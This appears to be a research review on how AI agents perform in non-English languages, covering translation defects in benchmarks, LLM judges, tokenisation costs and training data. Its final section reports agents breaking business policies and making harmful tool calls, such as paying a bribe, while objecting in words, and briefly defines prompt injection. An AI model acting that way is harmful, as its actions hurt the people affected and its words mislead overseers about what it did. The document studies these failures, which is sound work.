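The choice of tasks matters more. The study starts from tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all three English runs, but the model would have failed some of these in a fourth. If it fails one by chance in Hindi, the failure counts towards the gap even though language didn't cause it.

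About 24% of the non-English runs on these tasks failed. Based on the study's shares, roughly 13 of those percentage points came from the agent, 8 from translation and 2 from grading. If the agent's own slips would also make 5% of new English runs fail, its difficulties with other languages account for only about 8 points, about the same as translation defects. The 5% figure is plausible after three successes, since the English scores imply that about 9% of runs fail on tasks the agent has already solved twice.

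The shares for the other two causes are also uncertain, though less so. Caciolai and colleagues believe that their method labels some grading errors as translation defects, so the share for translation may be slightly too high and the share for grading too low. The shares also vary by language. Translation defects account for 16% of the failures in Turkish and 48% in Hindi, but each figure is based on only about 15 tasks.

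### How many tasks became impossible

Labelling failures only on tasks that the agent can do in English misses defects in tasks that it fails in both languages. Caciolai and colleagues therefore also estimated how often translation had made a task impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 had succeeded at least once in 74.5% of the 6,056 pairs of a task and a non-English language, so those translated tasks must be possible. The table shows the rest.

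| Result in English | Pairs never solved in the other language | Share due to translation | Impossible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 435 | 59% | 257 |
| Solved sometimes | 382 | 16% | 61 |
| Never solved | 728 | 10% | 72 |

The shares come from samples of each group. For tasks never solved in English, there was no successful run to compare with, so the researchers checked only whether the translation had changed the correct action. The last column totals 390 of the 6,056 pairs, or 6.4%. This figure counts only impossible tasks, so it excludes faulty translations that the agent solved anyway, such as the Indonesian task about titles.

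Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap mostly reflects the models' ability. But 6.4% is large compared with Claude Opus 4.7's gap in these runs, which is about 8 points by their main measure, pass@3. The first two rows contain 318 tasks (5.3% of all pairs) that the agent solved at least once in English but that translation made impossible. If better translations let the agent solve all of these at least once, the gap would shrink to about 3 points.

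More than half of the pass@3 gap may therefore come from translation, although only about a third of the failed runs do. Tasks that always fail are misleading about single runs, but they are the tasks that pass@3 counts as failures. Impossible tasks explain less of the gap for weaker agents, whose gaps are larger. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has an 18-point gap, and about 12 points would remain even if every impossible task counted against it.

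### How people checked the labels

Five linguists reviewed 149 of the model's labels in seven languages. They could not decide on nine and agreed with the model on 128 of the other 140 (91%). They saw the model's label before deciding, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labeled the cases themselves. They also saw only the agent's final answer, not the whole run.

Agreement was much lower in Japanese, at 15 of 22. The reviewers thought several of the failures blamed on the agent were translation defects. The agent's estimated share in Japanese, 57%, is therefore probably too high.

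### When a faithful translation is more ambiguous

It is hard to tell whether some failures come from the agent or the translation. In the earlier example, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted both contacts when asked in Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian to delete "my contact from the US", but not when asked in English. Caciolai and colleagues classify the missing articles and plural endings as a cause of agent failure in their introduction but as a translation defect in their analysis.

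A natural Chinese version would be 删除我在美国的联系人, which can mean one contact or several. This translation is faithful but loses the clue the task depends on. The English word "contact" is singular and the address book has two matches, so a careful agent notices the conflict. The Chinese sentence doesn't conflict with the address book, so an agent could reasonably delete both contacts. A translator could keep the clue by adding 那位, which makes the phrase mean "that contact of mine in the US", but a Chinese speaker who had one person in mind might not think to add it.

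The agent may be at fault for acting on its reading of the Chinese, though not for the reading itself. Deleting a contact is hard to undo and asking a question is easy, so when it is unclear whether the user means one person or two, the agent should arguably ask first. That standard concerns caution rather than language skill, and it should apply equally in English.

Testing the English request with "contacts" in the plural and the Chinese request with 那位 would help to separate caution from comprehension. If the agent deletes both contacts in the English version and asks in the Chinese one, it understands both languages and simply doesn't confirm deletions. The original failure would then count towards an estimate of harm to users, since Chinese speakers would lose contacts that English speakers keep, but not towards a measure of how well the agent understands Chinese.

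### Adapting tasks as well as translating them

In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) tested how much scores improve when people repair a translated test. They started from a machine translation of GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web, reading files and calculating. Linguists reviewed 165 tasks in each of five languages: Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Automatic checks and LLM judges flagged likely problems for them.

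Translation had made some of the answer keys wrong. One task asks for a country code, and the answer is "CUB", for Cuba, but the Arabic version had the word for a lion cub. In a German chess task, the answer key still had the English move "Rd5", although German players write "Td5" because a rook is a *Turm*. In one German task, the error was in the request, which the translation program had written in Italian with the answer included.

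The linguists also moved some tasks to a local setting. For example, a question about returning bottles on an American road trip became one about a road trip in Korea, with metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. The table shows success rates from a single run, averaged over the five languages.

| Model | English | Machine-translated | After review | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
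| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% | 32.8 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 40.6 | 19.4 |

The review removed between 50% and 70% of the gap. Repaired errors account for only part of this, because giving a task a local setting also changes the task. A question about Korean recycling may be easier to research in Korean than one about American highways. The reviewers tried to keep the difficulty equal, partly by searching the web themselves, but they didn't run agents on the tasks during the review. The remaining gaps range from 3 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic.

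Awkward wording was the most common problem but seems to have mattered least. Kim and colleagues checked how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed, in either direction, after a task was corrected. It changed in 68% of tasks where the question and answer had not matched, and in 41% of those with awkward wording. These figures are only a rough guide to each problem's effect, because many tasks had several problems and some results would change on a rerun even without a correction.

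Caciolai and colleagues changed only the translator. They had Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B translate the same tasks into ten languages, then tested each model as an agent on both sets of translations. Gemma's single-run success rate was 31.2% on its own translations and 27.2% on Qwen's. Qwen's was 32.7% on Gemma's translations and 28.9% on its own. Both agents scored about four points lower with Qwen, the weaker translator, and neither got an extra benefit from using its own translations. Two studies that use different translation programs can therefore report different gaps for the same agent.

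### Errors by simulated customers

The model that plays the customer in conversational tests can make mistakes too. *SEATauBench* used Qwen3-235B as the customer in every language. An LLM judge found a critical error by the customer in 21% of English conversations, compared with 22% to 28% when only the dialogue was in another language and 23% to 31% when everything was.

The agent's own critical errors rose somewhat more, from 38% in English to between 42% and 52% with everything translated. But a worse customer might have caused some of the agent's errors. The direction of this effect isn't certain, because the judge also counts customer errors that make the task too easy, such as revealing information the customer should have withheld.

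The customer and the agent also did not always stay in the assigned language. When only the dialogue was translated, the agent used the correct language in 75% to 82% of its turns. Some of the conversation was therefore in English, which may be one reason why translating the dialogue seemed to reduce performance so little.

### LLM judges in other languages

An LLM judge can make the measured gap too large by rejecting good Turkish more often than good English, or too small by missing errors in a language it handles poorly. LLM judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Its survey found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Only one of the 33 combined the verdicts of several judges.

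*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured the reliability of a model used as a judge, without human graders. The judge compares a good answer with a deliberately damaged copy, for instance one with sentences removed or numbers changed, and picks the better one. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The judge was a small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Chose the better answer | Same verdict in both orders |
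|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 63% |
| Hindi | 84% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% |

In Swahili, reversing the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict more than half the time. But the judge was inconsistent in English too, and the test used only ten original answers per language. One kind of damage removes capitalised words, but Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters, so the damaged answers may not be equally bad in every language. KC also describes a version for judging agents' tool calls, but gives no results for it.

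A larger judge can do much better. Caciolai and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with human graders on 153 runs in which the judge's decision mattered. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.97 in English and Chinese and at least 0.89 in the other nine languages. However, people had graded only the English runs, which the researchers then translated. The result shows that translation rarely changes the judge's verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge is equally good at grading what an agent writes in Turkish.

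The same judge still made mistakes in the main experiment. It rejected a Spanish run for misspelling the name Dupont as "Dupon", though the agent never wrote that. It also rejected two Japanese runs because the agent left out the currency of a price, but accepted a third with the same omission.

### Requests as people write them

Translated requests also differ from what people type. A Hindi speaker who wants to know the humidity in Miami might write "agle 7 din Miami mein humidity kitni rahegi?", which mixes English words into Hindi and uses the Latin alphabet. A test that translates everything into standard Hindi in Devanagari omits such requests.

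It is hard to predict whether requests in romanised Hindi would be easier for agents than requests in Devanagari. Arguments should be in the wrong language less often, since a city name, for example, is already in Latin letters. But romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, and a Hindi product name in Latin letters won't match a catalogue in Devanagari.

Caciolai and colleagues examined 939 tasks in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese and found that Claude Opus 4.7 failed 88 of them because of a problem with scripts. Most often, it searched for a name in one script when the tool required another, often after writing both forms in its reasoning. In 53 of the 88, the test's data used scripts inconsistently, and they expect such inconsistency to be at least as common in real data. They also cite *TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of telecom agents in English and Arabic, in which the gaps widened in a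 freely bilingual setting.

Machine-translated requests can also be easier for an agent than requests users write in their own language. Kim and colleagues point out that when a translation is literal, an agent can often translate it back into English and solve the original task. A request that someone writes in Korean has no English original, and it may leave out details that an English speaker would include. Fixing translation errors would shrink the measured gap, but the gap for real users could still be larger than the corrected figure.

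A direct comparison would keep the tools, database and correct result the same, and change only who writes the request. Researchers could describe a goal to native speakers, perhaps with pictures to avoid suggesting wording, and let them type the request as they normally would. The difference between scores on these requests and on translated ones would show how far the results of translated tests are from what users experience.

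## Why some languages lose more than others: training data, script and token counts

*MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of tool calling across languages, covering 52. It converts an older collection of voice-assistant requests, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather, into 47,020 single-call tasks with 55 functions. It tests 21 models released between July 2023 and April 2025, none of which reasons before answering.

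Amazon's Nova Premier, the best of the 2025 models tested, produced a fully correct call for 57.37% of English requests but only 6.81% of Amharic ones (13 out of 191). It averaged 34% across all 52 languages. In the website tests that Monjur and colleagues ran in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 79% of the tasks in Amharic, seven percentage points fewer than in English. The two tests are too different to measure progress, but newer models can clearly handle some tasks in Amharic.

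### Copying the user's words exactly

The scores in *MASSIVE-Agents* are low even in English because each argument must repeat the user's words exactly. If someone asks for an alarm at "seven in the morning" and the model writes "07:00", the call fails. Luo and colleagues used the opposite convention, requiring values to be in English.

Kulkarni and colleagues tried two English prompts. The first was BFCL's standard prompt. The second added one worked example and told the model to keep values exactly as they appear in the request.

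| Model | Prompt | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Standard | 34% | English, 57% | Amharic, 7% |
| Nova Premier | With example | 40% | English, 64% | Amharic, 13% |
| Nova Pro | Standard | 24% | English, 48% | Polish, 11% |
| Nova Pro | With example | 43% | English, 59% | Kannada, 25% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Standard | 13% | Thai, 27% | Hungarian, 4% |
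| Claude 3 Opus | With example | 36% | English, 59% | Kannada, 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Standard | 19% | Thai, 41% | Mongolian, 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | With example | 30% | Thai, 55% | Welsh, 13% |

Amharic and Javanese came near the bottom for most models, as expected from a shortage of training data. But a shortage can't explain why Polish and Hungarian, which have plenty of text online, came last for two of the models, or why Thai, which surely has much less text than English, came first for two.

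Grammar may explain some of this, because Polish and Hungarian nouns change their endings. The Polish for "in Kraków" is *w Krakowie*, so the accepted value is "Krakowie", and a model that changes it to the base form, "Kraków", fails. Thai words don't change form, so a model has less reason to alter them. This is a guess, but it fits the results from the second prompt, under which Polish and Hungarian no longer ranked last.

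The set of tasks also differs by language. Removing poor annotations left 1,952 tasks in English, 455 in Thai and 53 in Khmer, and the Khmer tasks cover only 16 of the 55 functions. The ranking of languages is therefore rough, especially in the middle.

Choosing the function was much easier than filling in its arguments. With the standard prompt, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right function for 87% of requests, averaged over all languages, but got the whole call right for only 27%.

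Kulkarni and colleagues also translated the function descriptions into six languages. For the same Claude model, translated descriptions raised scores by a relative 45% in Hindi and 29% in Japanese, but only 2% in Spanish. Translating the general instructions as well cancelled some or all of these gains. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a fully Japanese prompt cut the Japanese score by 73%. Translated descriptions may therefore help strong models but harm weak ones. This could partly explain why Kubrak and colleagues, who tested small models, found that Arabic descriptions hurt performance. The samples have only about 190 requests per language and the starting scores were low, so the percentages exaggerate the number of calls that changed.

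### Two kinds of scarcity

A model learns a language mainly in pretraining, from text taken mostly from the web. It learns to call tools mostly later, from examples of requests and correct calls. A language can be scarce at either stage, and the resulting errors should differ. A model trained on little Igbo text will misread an Igbo request. A model trained on plenty of Hindi text but few Hindi tool calls may understand the request but choose the wrong script, Devanagari or Latin, for a city name in the call.

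Developers disclose little about the languages they train on. Meta's Llama 3 is an exception, and only 8% of its training text was in languages other than English, according to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). *ATLAS* also reports that MADLAD-400, a web collection covering more than 400 languages, has less than 0.3% as much text in each of Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili as in English, even though Kuang and colleagues rank Hindi as a medium-resource language.

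A limited search found no comparable shares for Chinese or Igbo. Luo and colleagues assume that Igbo training data is scarce without measuring it. They are almost certainly right, but their results can't show how much more Igbo text, or how many Igbo tool calls, a model would need.

The evidence about the second kind of scarcity is more direct. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, the same pretrained model filled in arguments correctly for 75% of one set of Arabic requests after training on Arabic tool calls, but for 61% after training on English ones. It found the right function about equally often after either training (98% and 97%). Since the pretraining was identical, a shortage of Arabic tool calls must account for the difference. This shortage mainly affects arguments, as do the mismatches in Chinese and Hindi.

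### What more text buys

Researchers describe the effect of training data with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it has processed. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Longpre and colleagues fitted such a law to 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

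N is the number of parameters and D is the effective amount of text. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the researchers estimate it from the runs along with A, B, α and β. For a language such as Swahili, D has three parts:

D = S(Swahili text) + Σ τᵢ S(text in related language i) + τ_other S(all other text)

The weights τ represent how much text in another language is worth for Swahili. The function S discounts repeated text. For U words of distinct Swahili text, the first pass counts in full and each further pass counts for less. The total can never exceed U(1 + 1/λ), where λ measures how fast repeated text loses its value. For example, if λ were 0.5, endless repetition would be worth at most three times as much as the first pass. Longpre and colleagues saw gains flatten this way in Hindi and Swahili, where training soon used up the available text. After that, only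 new text, other languages or a larger model can help much.

How well a model learns a language depends heavily on the other languages in its training data, as well as on that language's own share. To check the law, the researchers predicted the loss for mixtures of languages that they had left out of the fitting. A version that used only the amount of text in the language itself explained 64% of the variation. Adding all other text as a single quantity raised this to 66%, and giving separate weights to particular languages raised it to 82%. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) likewise finds that the total transfer from other languages predicts the loss in English, French, German and Korean.

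Script affects how much training on one language helps or hinders a model in another. Longpre and colleagues trained models half on one language and half on another. Their transfer score is zero if such a model needs as much text in the target language as a model trained on that language alone, and negative if it needs more. On average, the second language hindered training, but less when the pair shared a script (−0.23) than when it did not (−0.39). English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the scores for the rest.

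On this evidence, English training text should help models more with Indonesian and Turkish than with Hindi or Japanese. But a shared alphabet is not enough, since models often misread Igbo, which also uses Latin letters.

These laws predict loss, and nobody has shown how many more correct tool calls a given reduction in loss brings. They are also least informative about the rarest languages. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) fits loss accurately in bilingual training when a language's share is between 1% and 99%, but a mixture of English and Hindi in the proportions of MADLAD-400 would be less than 0.3% Hindi. More text in a language very probably makes an agent better in it, though nobody knows by how much. Kuang and colleagues found a steady decline from high- to low-resource languages, which is consistent with such a benefit.

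### Chinese and Japanese do worse than their data would suggest

Kuang and colleagues classify Chinese and Japanese as high-resource languages, and Indonesian and Turkish as medium-resource. But in the phone tasks of Caciolai and colleagues, all seven agents did worse in Chinese than in Indonesian, which suggests that the amount of training text is not the only factor. The table gives the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, averaged over the four kinds of task.

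| Agent | Spanish | Indonesian | Turkish | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% | 76% | 75% | 71% | 69% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 61% | 60% | 54% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 54% | 51% | 53% | 49% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 58% | 53% | 54% | 53% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55% | 52% | 50% | 51% | 42% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 scored between 59.9% and 60.9% in all seven languages that use the Latin alphabet, and between 51% and 56% in the other three. Other agents' scores follow script less closely. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better in German and Italian (71% each) than in Chinese. Kimi 2.6 did no better in Chinese than in Indonesian, although it comes from a Chinese company, which presumably trained it on a good deal of Chinese.

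*SEATauBench* reports the reverse order. With everything translated, agents did better in Chinese than in Indonesian, and worst in Thai. Script can't fully explain the differences either, because neither Chinese nor Thai uses the Latin alphabet.

Translation faults account for part of the contradiction. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that, on tasks Claude Opus 4.7 could solve in English, 12.5% of its runs in Chinese failed because of the agent's own errors, almost the same as in French (12.6%). The estimate is 8.9% in Indonesian, 14.1% in Hindi, 17.8% in Japanese and 20.9% in Turkish. Chinese looked hard for this agent largely because 45% of its Chinese failures came from translation. Turkish had few translation faults, so the agent made more errors of its own there than its score suggests.

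Each of these estimates rests on about 15 tasks. The published intervals are 8% to 17% for Chinese and 17% to 24% for Turkish, and disputed labels probably inflate the Japanese figure. The estimates are good enough to show that Chinese is not exceptionally hard for Claude Opus 4.7, but not to rank all ten languages.

The kind of task probably explains more of the contradiction. An agent in *SEATauBench* mostly handles identifiers such as order numbers, while an agent on the simulated phone has to find people, messages and events by name, and a name can be written in several ways.

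### One name, several spellings

The Japanese surname Tanaka can appear as 田中, たなか, タナカ or Tanaka. A Chinese contact might be 王伟 in a message and Wang Wei in an email address. If an agent searches for one form and the tool has stored another, the search finds nothing. Turkish has a milder version of the problem because it attaches endings to names. "To Ayşe" is *Ayşe'ye*, so the agent has to remove the ending before it searches.

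Caciolai and colleagues estimate that mishandled scripts lowered Claude Opus 4.7's pass@3 score by about two points in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, which they describe as about half the gap to languages such as Spanish and Indonesian. Their published scores suggest a smaller share. The three languages average 71.2%, while Spanish and Indonesian average 77.7%, so two points is about a third of the gap. The gap to the average for all seven Latin-alphabet languages is 3.5 points, and two points is somewhat more than half of that.

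More pretraining text would not necessarily prevent these failures, because the agent can read both forms of the name but searches for only one. An agent that tried the other spelling after an empty result would help Hindi and Japanese speakers equally, regardless of how much text it was trained on in each language.

### Why the same request takes more tokens

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build the list from a sample of text and give the most common sequences their own tokens. If the sample is mostly English, "weather" is likely to be one token and its Tamil equivalent, வானிலை, several. Companies usually charge by the token, and a model can hold only a limited number of tokens at once.

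Kuang and colleagues counted tokens in the same food-delivery, travel and shopping conversations in each language. The table shows the average count for the eight low-resource languages as a multiple of the English count. "Fixed text" is the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's first message.

| Model | Fixed text | All input | Output | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.51 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
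| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.66 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.10 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.89 | 1.90 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

The agents took about as many turns as in English but used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens. In the high-resource languages other than English, they used 0.78 to 1.23 times as many in total. The fixed text has the same content in every language, so its token count relative to English depends only on how long the translation is and how finely the model splits it.

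The effect on the bill depends on how a company prices input and output. If w is the share of the English bill that pays for input, then

cost ratio = w × input ratio + (1 − w) × output ratio

With Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation in Tamil or Khmer costs between 1.66 and 2.06 times as much as the same conversation in English, whatever the prices, before any discount for repeated input. Across the whole benchmark, the model's success rate was also 13% lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. If the same proportion held for these conversations, each completed task would cost about 1.9 to 2.4 times as much as in English.

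Longer conversations cost more still, because the application sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. If the fixed text has F tokens and each turn adds g more, the total input over n turns is

nF + g × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. On the shopping tasks, where agents often searched repeatedly, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1.71 times as many turns in low-resource languages as in English. If each turn also took twice as many tokens, the second term would be nearly six times as large (2 × 1.71² ≈ 5.8).

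### Running out of space

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. If a language takes twice as many tokens as English to express the same content, a 131,000-token window holds only as much as a window of about 65,000 tokens would in English. A long task can then fail because its history no longer fits.

Caciolai and colleagues initially gave their open models a window of 131,000 tokens. The runs that exceeded it were concentrated in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, where they made up as much as 20%, 34% and 44% of runs, respectively. The researchers then repeated these failed runs with the largest window each model allows. These failures should therefore have little effect on the published scores, but a business that keeps the smaller window to save memory would still face all of them.

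Tokenisation may not be the only reason the Hindi runs grew so long. In the medium-resource group, which includes Hindi, the fixed text took between 1.23 and 1.53 times as many tokens as in English. That increase alone seems too small to overfill the context window in nearly half of all runs, unless many English runs come close to the limit or the open models split Hindi into many more tokens than that. Agents that repeat searches or read more before they act would also fill the window.

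A comparison of the five models gives little support to the idea that tokenisation also causes errors, though words split into fragments may be harder for a model to learn. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest token ratio for fixed text but the largest relative loss of success from high- to low-resource languages, at 21%. GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest ratio and loses 19%, and the other three lose 12% or 13% with ratios in between. Five models are too few to rule out an effect. Comparing languages within a single model hardly helps to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of training data, because the languages with the most tokens per word are mostly those with the least training text.

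### Larger models

Adding languages to a model's training can make it worse at each of them, because they compete for the model's limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that this penalty shrinks as models grow, so agents built on larger models might have smaller performance gaps between languages.

Caciolai and colleagues tested the idea with four Qwen 3.5 models. The table shows success on single runs in English and the average across the ten other languages.

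| Model | Active parameters | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 3 billion | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 | 45% |
| 122B-A10B | 10 billion | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 38% |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 | 38% |
| 397B-A17B | 17 billion | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 | 40% |

The gap shows no clear trend with total model size. From the smallest of the four models (27B) to the largest, it is 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points. The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models grow, from 8.1 to 12.7 points, but they order the models by average score, not size. The gap mainly follows the English score, since a model that solves more tasks in English has more to lose. The relative loss is highest for the model with the fewest active parameters and nearly the same for the other three.

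Users of every language still gain from a better model. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, the success rate roughly doubled in other languages, from 9.7% to 18.8%, and tripled in Hindi, from 3.0% to 9.2%. But the strongest model solved fewer than a third as many tasks in Hindi as in English, and in Japanese it did worse than the 27B model (10.0% against 12.5%).

The Llama 3.1 models in *MASSIVE-Agents* cover a wider range of sizes. With the standard prompt, the 8B model scored 20.0% in English and averaged about 8.9% in the other 51 languages. The 405B model, with about 50 times as many parameters, scored 46.3% in English and averaged about 25.2% in the others. The gap grew from 11 to 21 points, but as a share of the English score it fell only somewhat, from 56% to 46%.

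Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size. The Qwen models also differ in design, and all of them score so low that a few tasks can shift the percentages. These results don't rule out that scale can narrow the relative gap, but developers can't assume that a larger model from the same family will close it.

### Tool choice inside the model

If choosing a tool is easier than filling in its arguments, models may represent the tool in much the same way whatever the language of the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked for this shared representation in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. For each tool, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of an English request that called for it and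 used this as the tool's vector. They then checked which of these English vectors was closest to the hidden state of each new request, using requests in eight languages.

Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool out of five for between 93% and 100% of requests in Chinese, Japanese, French, Spanish, German, Korean and Arabic. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Gemma 3 4B chose correctly for 93% of requests in French but only 67% in Japanese and 60% in Korean. Adding a short description of each tool raised Gemma's accuracy to 100% in Japanese and 93% in Korean.

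The researchers also changed the model's hidden state directly. To switch the model from one tool to another, such as from weather to stock prices, they subtracted the first tool's vector from the second's and added the difference while the model processed a request. Although the vectors were learned from English requests, this switched the model to the intended tool in 90 to 100% of trials in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish.

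These results may reflect how well the models understand the request more than how they represent tools. In a harder English test with ten similar tools, a separate program that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the best model's hidden states did. The switching is also less impressive if the researchers made the change at the model's last layer, as they did in the main experiment. A change there works largely by making the first piece of the new tool's name more likely, and that name is the same whatever language the user writes in.

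The experiment is small, with 15 requests per language for matching and ten pairs of tools for switching, so 60% in Korean means nine requests out of 15. The tool definitions were always in English. Wu and colleagues tested no low-resource language, so their results don't show whether an Igbo or Amharic request would reach the same region of the hidden state. They tried to control argument values in the same way and failed. Their findings fit but don't explain the pattern in Chinese and Hindi, where models usually choose the right tool and then write the argument in the wrong language.

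### What laboratories publish

Most laboratories' own reports offer little help in choosing a model for Turkish or Hindi customers. According to Caciolai and colleagues, developers of leading agents mostly limit multilingual testing to single questions about factual knowledge, such as those in Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam. Some report no multilingual results, including OpenAI in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which describes the model's tests and risks.

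A model can do well on such an exam in Japanese and still fail as an agent. Each exam question is short and contains everything the model needs. An agent may have to find 田中 in an address book that lists the name as Tanaka, keep a long history within its context window, or choose the right language for a search. High exam scores do rule out the explanation that an agent fails because its model can barely read the language.

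The technical report on Muse Glimmer 30B is an exception because it measures tasks carried out in other languages separately from translation. Researchers at Amazon, Meta and Alibaba have also published agent results by language or language group, and those at Amazon and Alibaba included their own companies' models. But these results are in research papers, which cover only the models the researchers chose and often appear after a newer version is on sale.

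## Whether agents keep to their safety rules in other languages

An agent can break its safety rules in at least three ways. It can ignore a policy of the business that runs it, for instance by refunding a purchase the policy excludes. It can carry out a harmful request that it would refuse in English. Or it can follow instructions that someone has planted in an email or web page it reads during an innocent task, which is called prompt injection. The user is an honest customer in the first case, the attacker in the second and the victim in the third, so a safeguard against one may not prevent the others.

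The evidence on whether agents follow business policies comes mostly from ordinary service tasks. In *SEATauBench*, for example, GPT-5-mini broke the shop's guidelines more often when everything was translated than when it was in English. Businesses also enforce policies with software that limits which tools an agent may call, how often and in what order. They usually design these limits around English runs, but the same agent may take different steps in Hindi.

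Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, measured how much an agent's steps differ between languages by giving eight models matching tasks in up to 41 languages and comparing the sequences of tool calls. Their score is the agreement between runs in two languages divided by the agreement between two runs in the same language. With random word choice switched off, four of the larger models each scored 71 to 73%. These scores overstate the consistency, because sequences from unrelated tasks also agree more than half the time by chance. Correcting for this lowers the scores to roughly a fifth.

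This study shows that a safeguard may have to handle a different sequence of tool calls in Hindi than in English. Agents often translated the task into English first, for example, so a call limit that suits English runs could stop a Hindi run before it finishes. The study doesn't show that agents break more rules in Hindi, because its tools never ran and its tasks had nothing to do with safety.

### Refusing in words while acting

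A chatbot produces only text, so when it refuses a harmful request, nothing further happens. An agent produces text and tool calls separately, and the software runs the calls regardless of the text. In one Portuguese test, Qwen3-14B received a request to pay a bribe. It called the payment tool, which would have sent the money in a real system, and only then warned that bribery is illegal and suggested lawful alternatives.

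For *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) wrote 108 clearly unethical workplace requests in Portuguese and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. They gave each of 30 models 21 ordinary office tools, none harmful in itself. Every request came in six versions, one plain and five with an added sentence of social pressure, such as a claim of urgency. They ran each version under two system prompts, one of which told the model to refuse unethical requests.

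Of about 194,400 runs, 16,822 contained a tool call that could have changed something. An LLM judge read the request, reply and tool calls in each of these and classed 15,940 as harmful, or 8.2% of all runs. In 1,441 of the harmful runs (9% of them, and less than 1% of all runs), the model had refused or objected in words. Counting tool calls alone would overstate the harm, because in another 685 runs the model used a tool defensively, for instance to report the request to the compliance department.

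Bonás and colleagues later replayed the calls in a simulated company. The calls changed something in 69% of the runs where the model had refused or objected, compared with 74% of the runs where it had complied. Refusing or objecting therefore did little to make the calls harmless.

It is uncertain exactly how often models refuse but still make a harmful call. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases without seeing the model's name, and confirmed only 14 of the 21 that the judge had classed as a refusal with a harmful call. Adjusting for both false positives and missed cases raises the share among runs with a substantive call from 8.6% to 12.9%, with an interval from 5% to 24%. In Mandarin, the share is 40% under the prompt that tells models to refuse, but two Llama models account for 250 of those 268 cases, so the high share seems to be due more to particular models than to the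 language.

### Which language differences survive correction

A study that makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bonás and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. They also compared each model's results with its own results in English, so that one very unsafe model could not produce the overall result alone.

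| Language | Told to refuse: models worse / better than in English | Corrected p | Not told to refuse: worse / better | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 | 0.37 | 22 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 | 0.46 | 19 / 7 | 0.16 |

Four of the eight differences remain statistically significant. The second Hindi result is weak, since its p-value rises to 0.08 on the 102 scenarios with complete data. The differences are also small for a typical model. Among the 28 models with complete data, harmful action was 2.0 percentage points more common in Hindi than in English when models were told to refuse, and 0.4 points more common in Portuguese. Without that instruction, it was 3.5 points more common in Spanish than in English.

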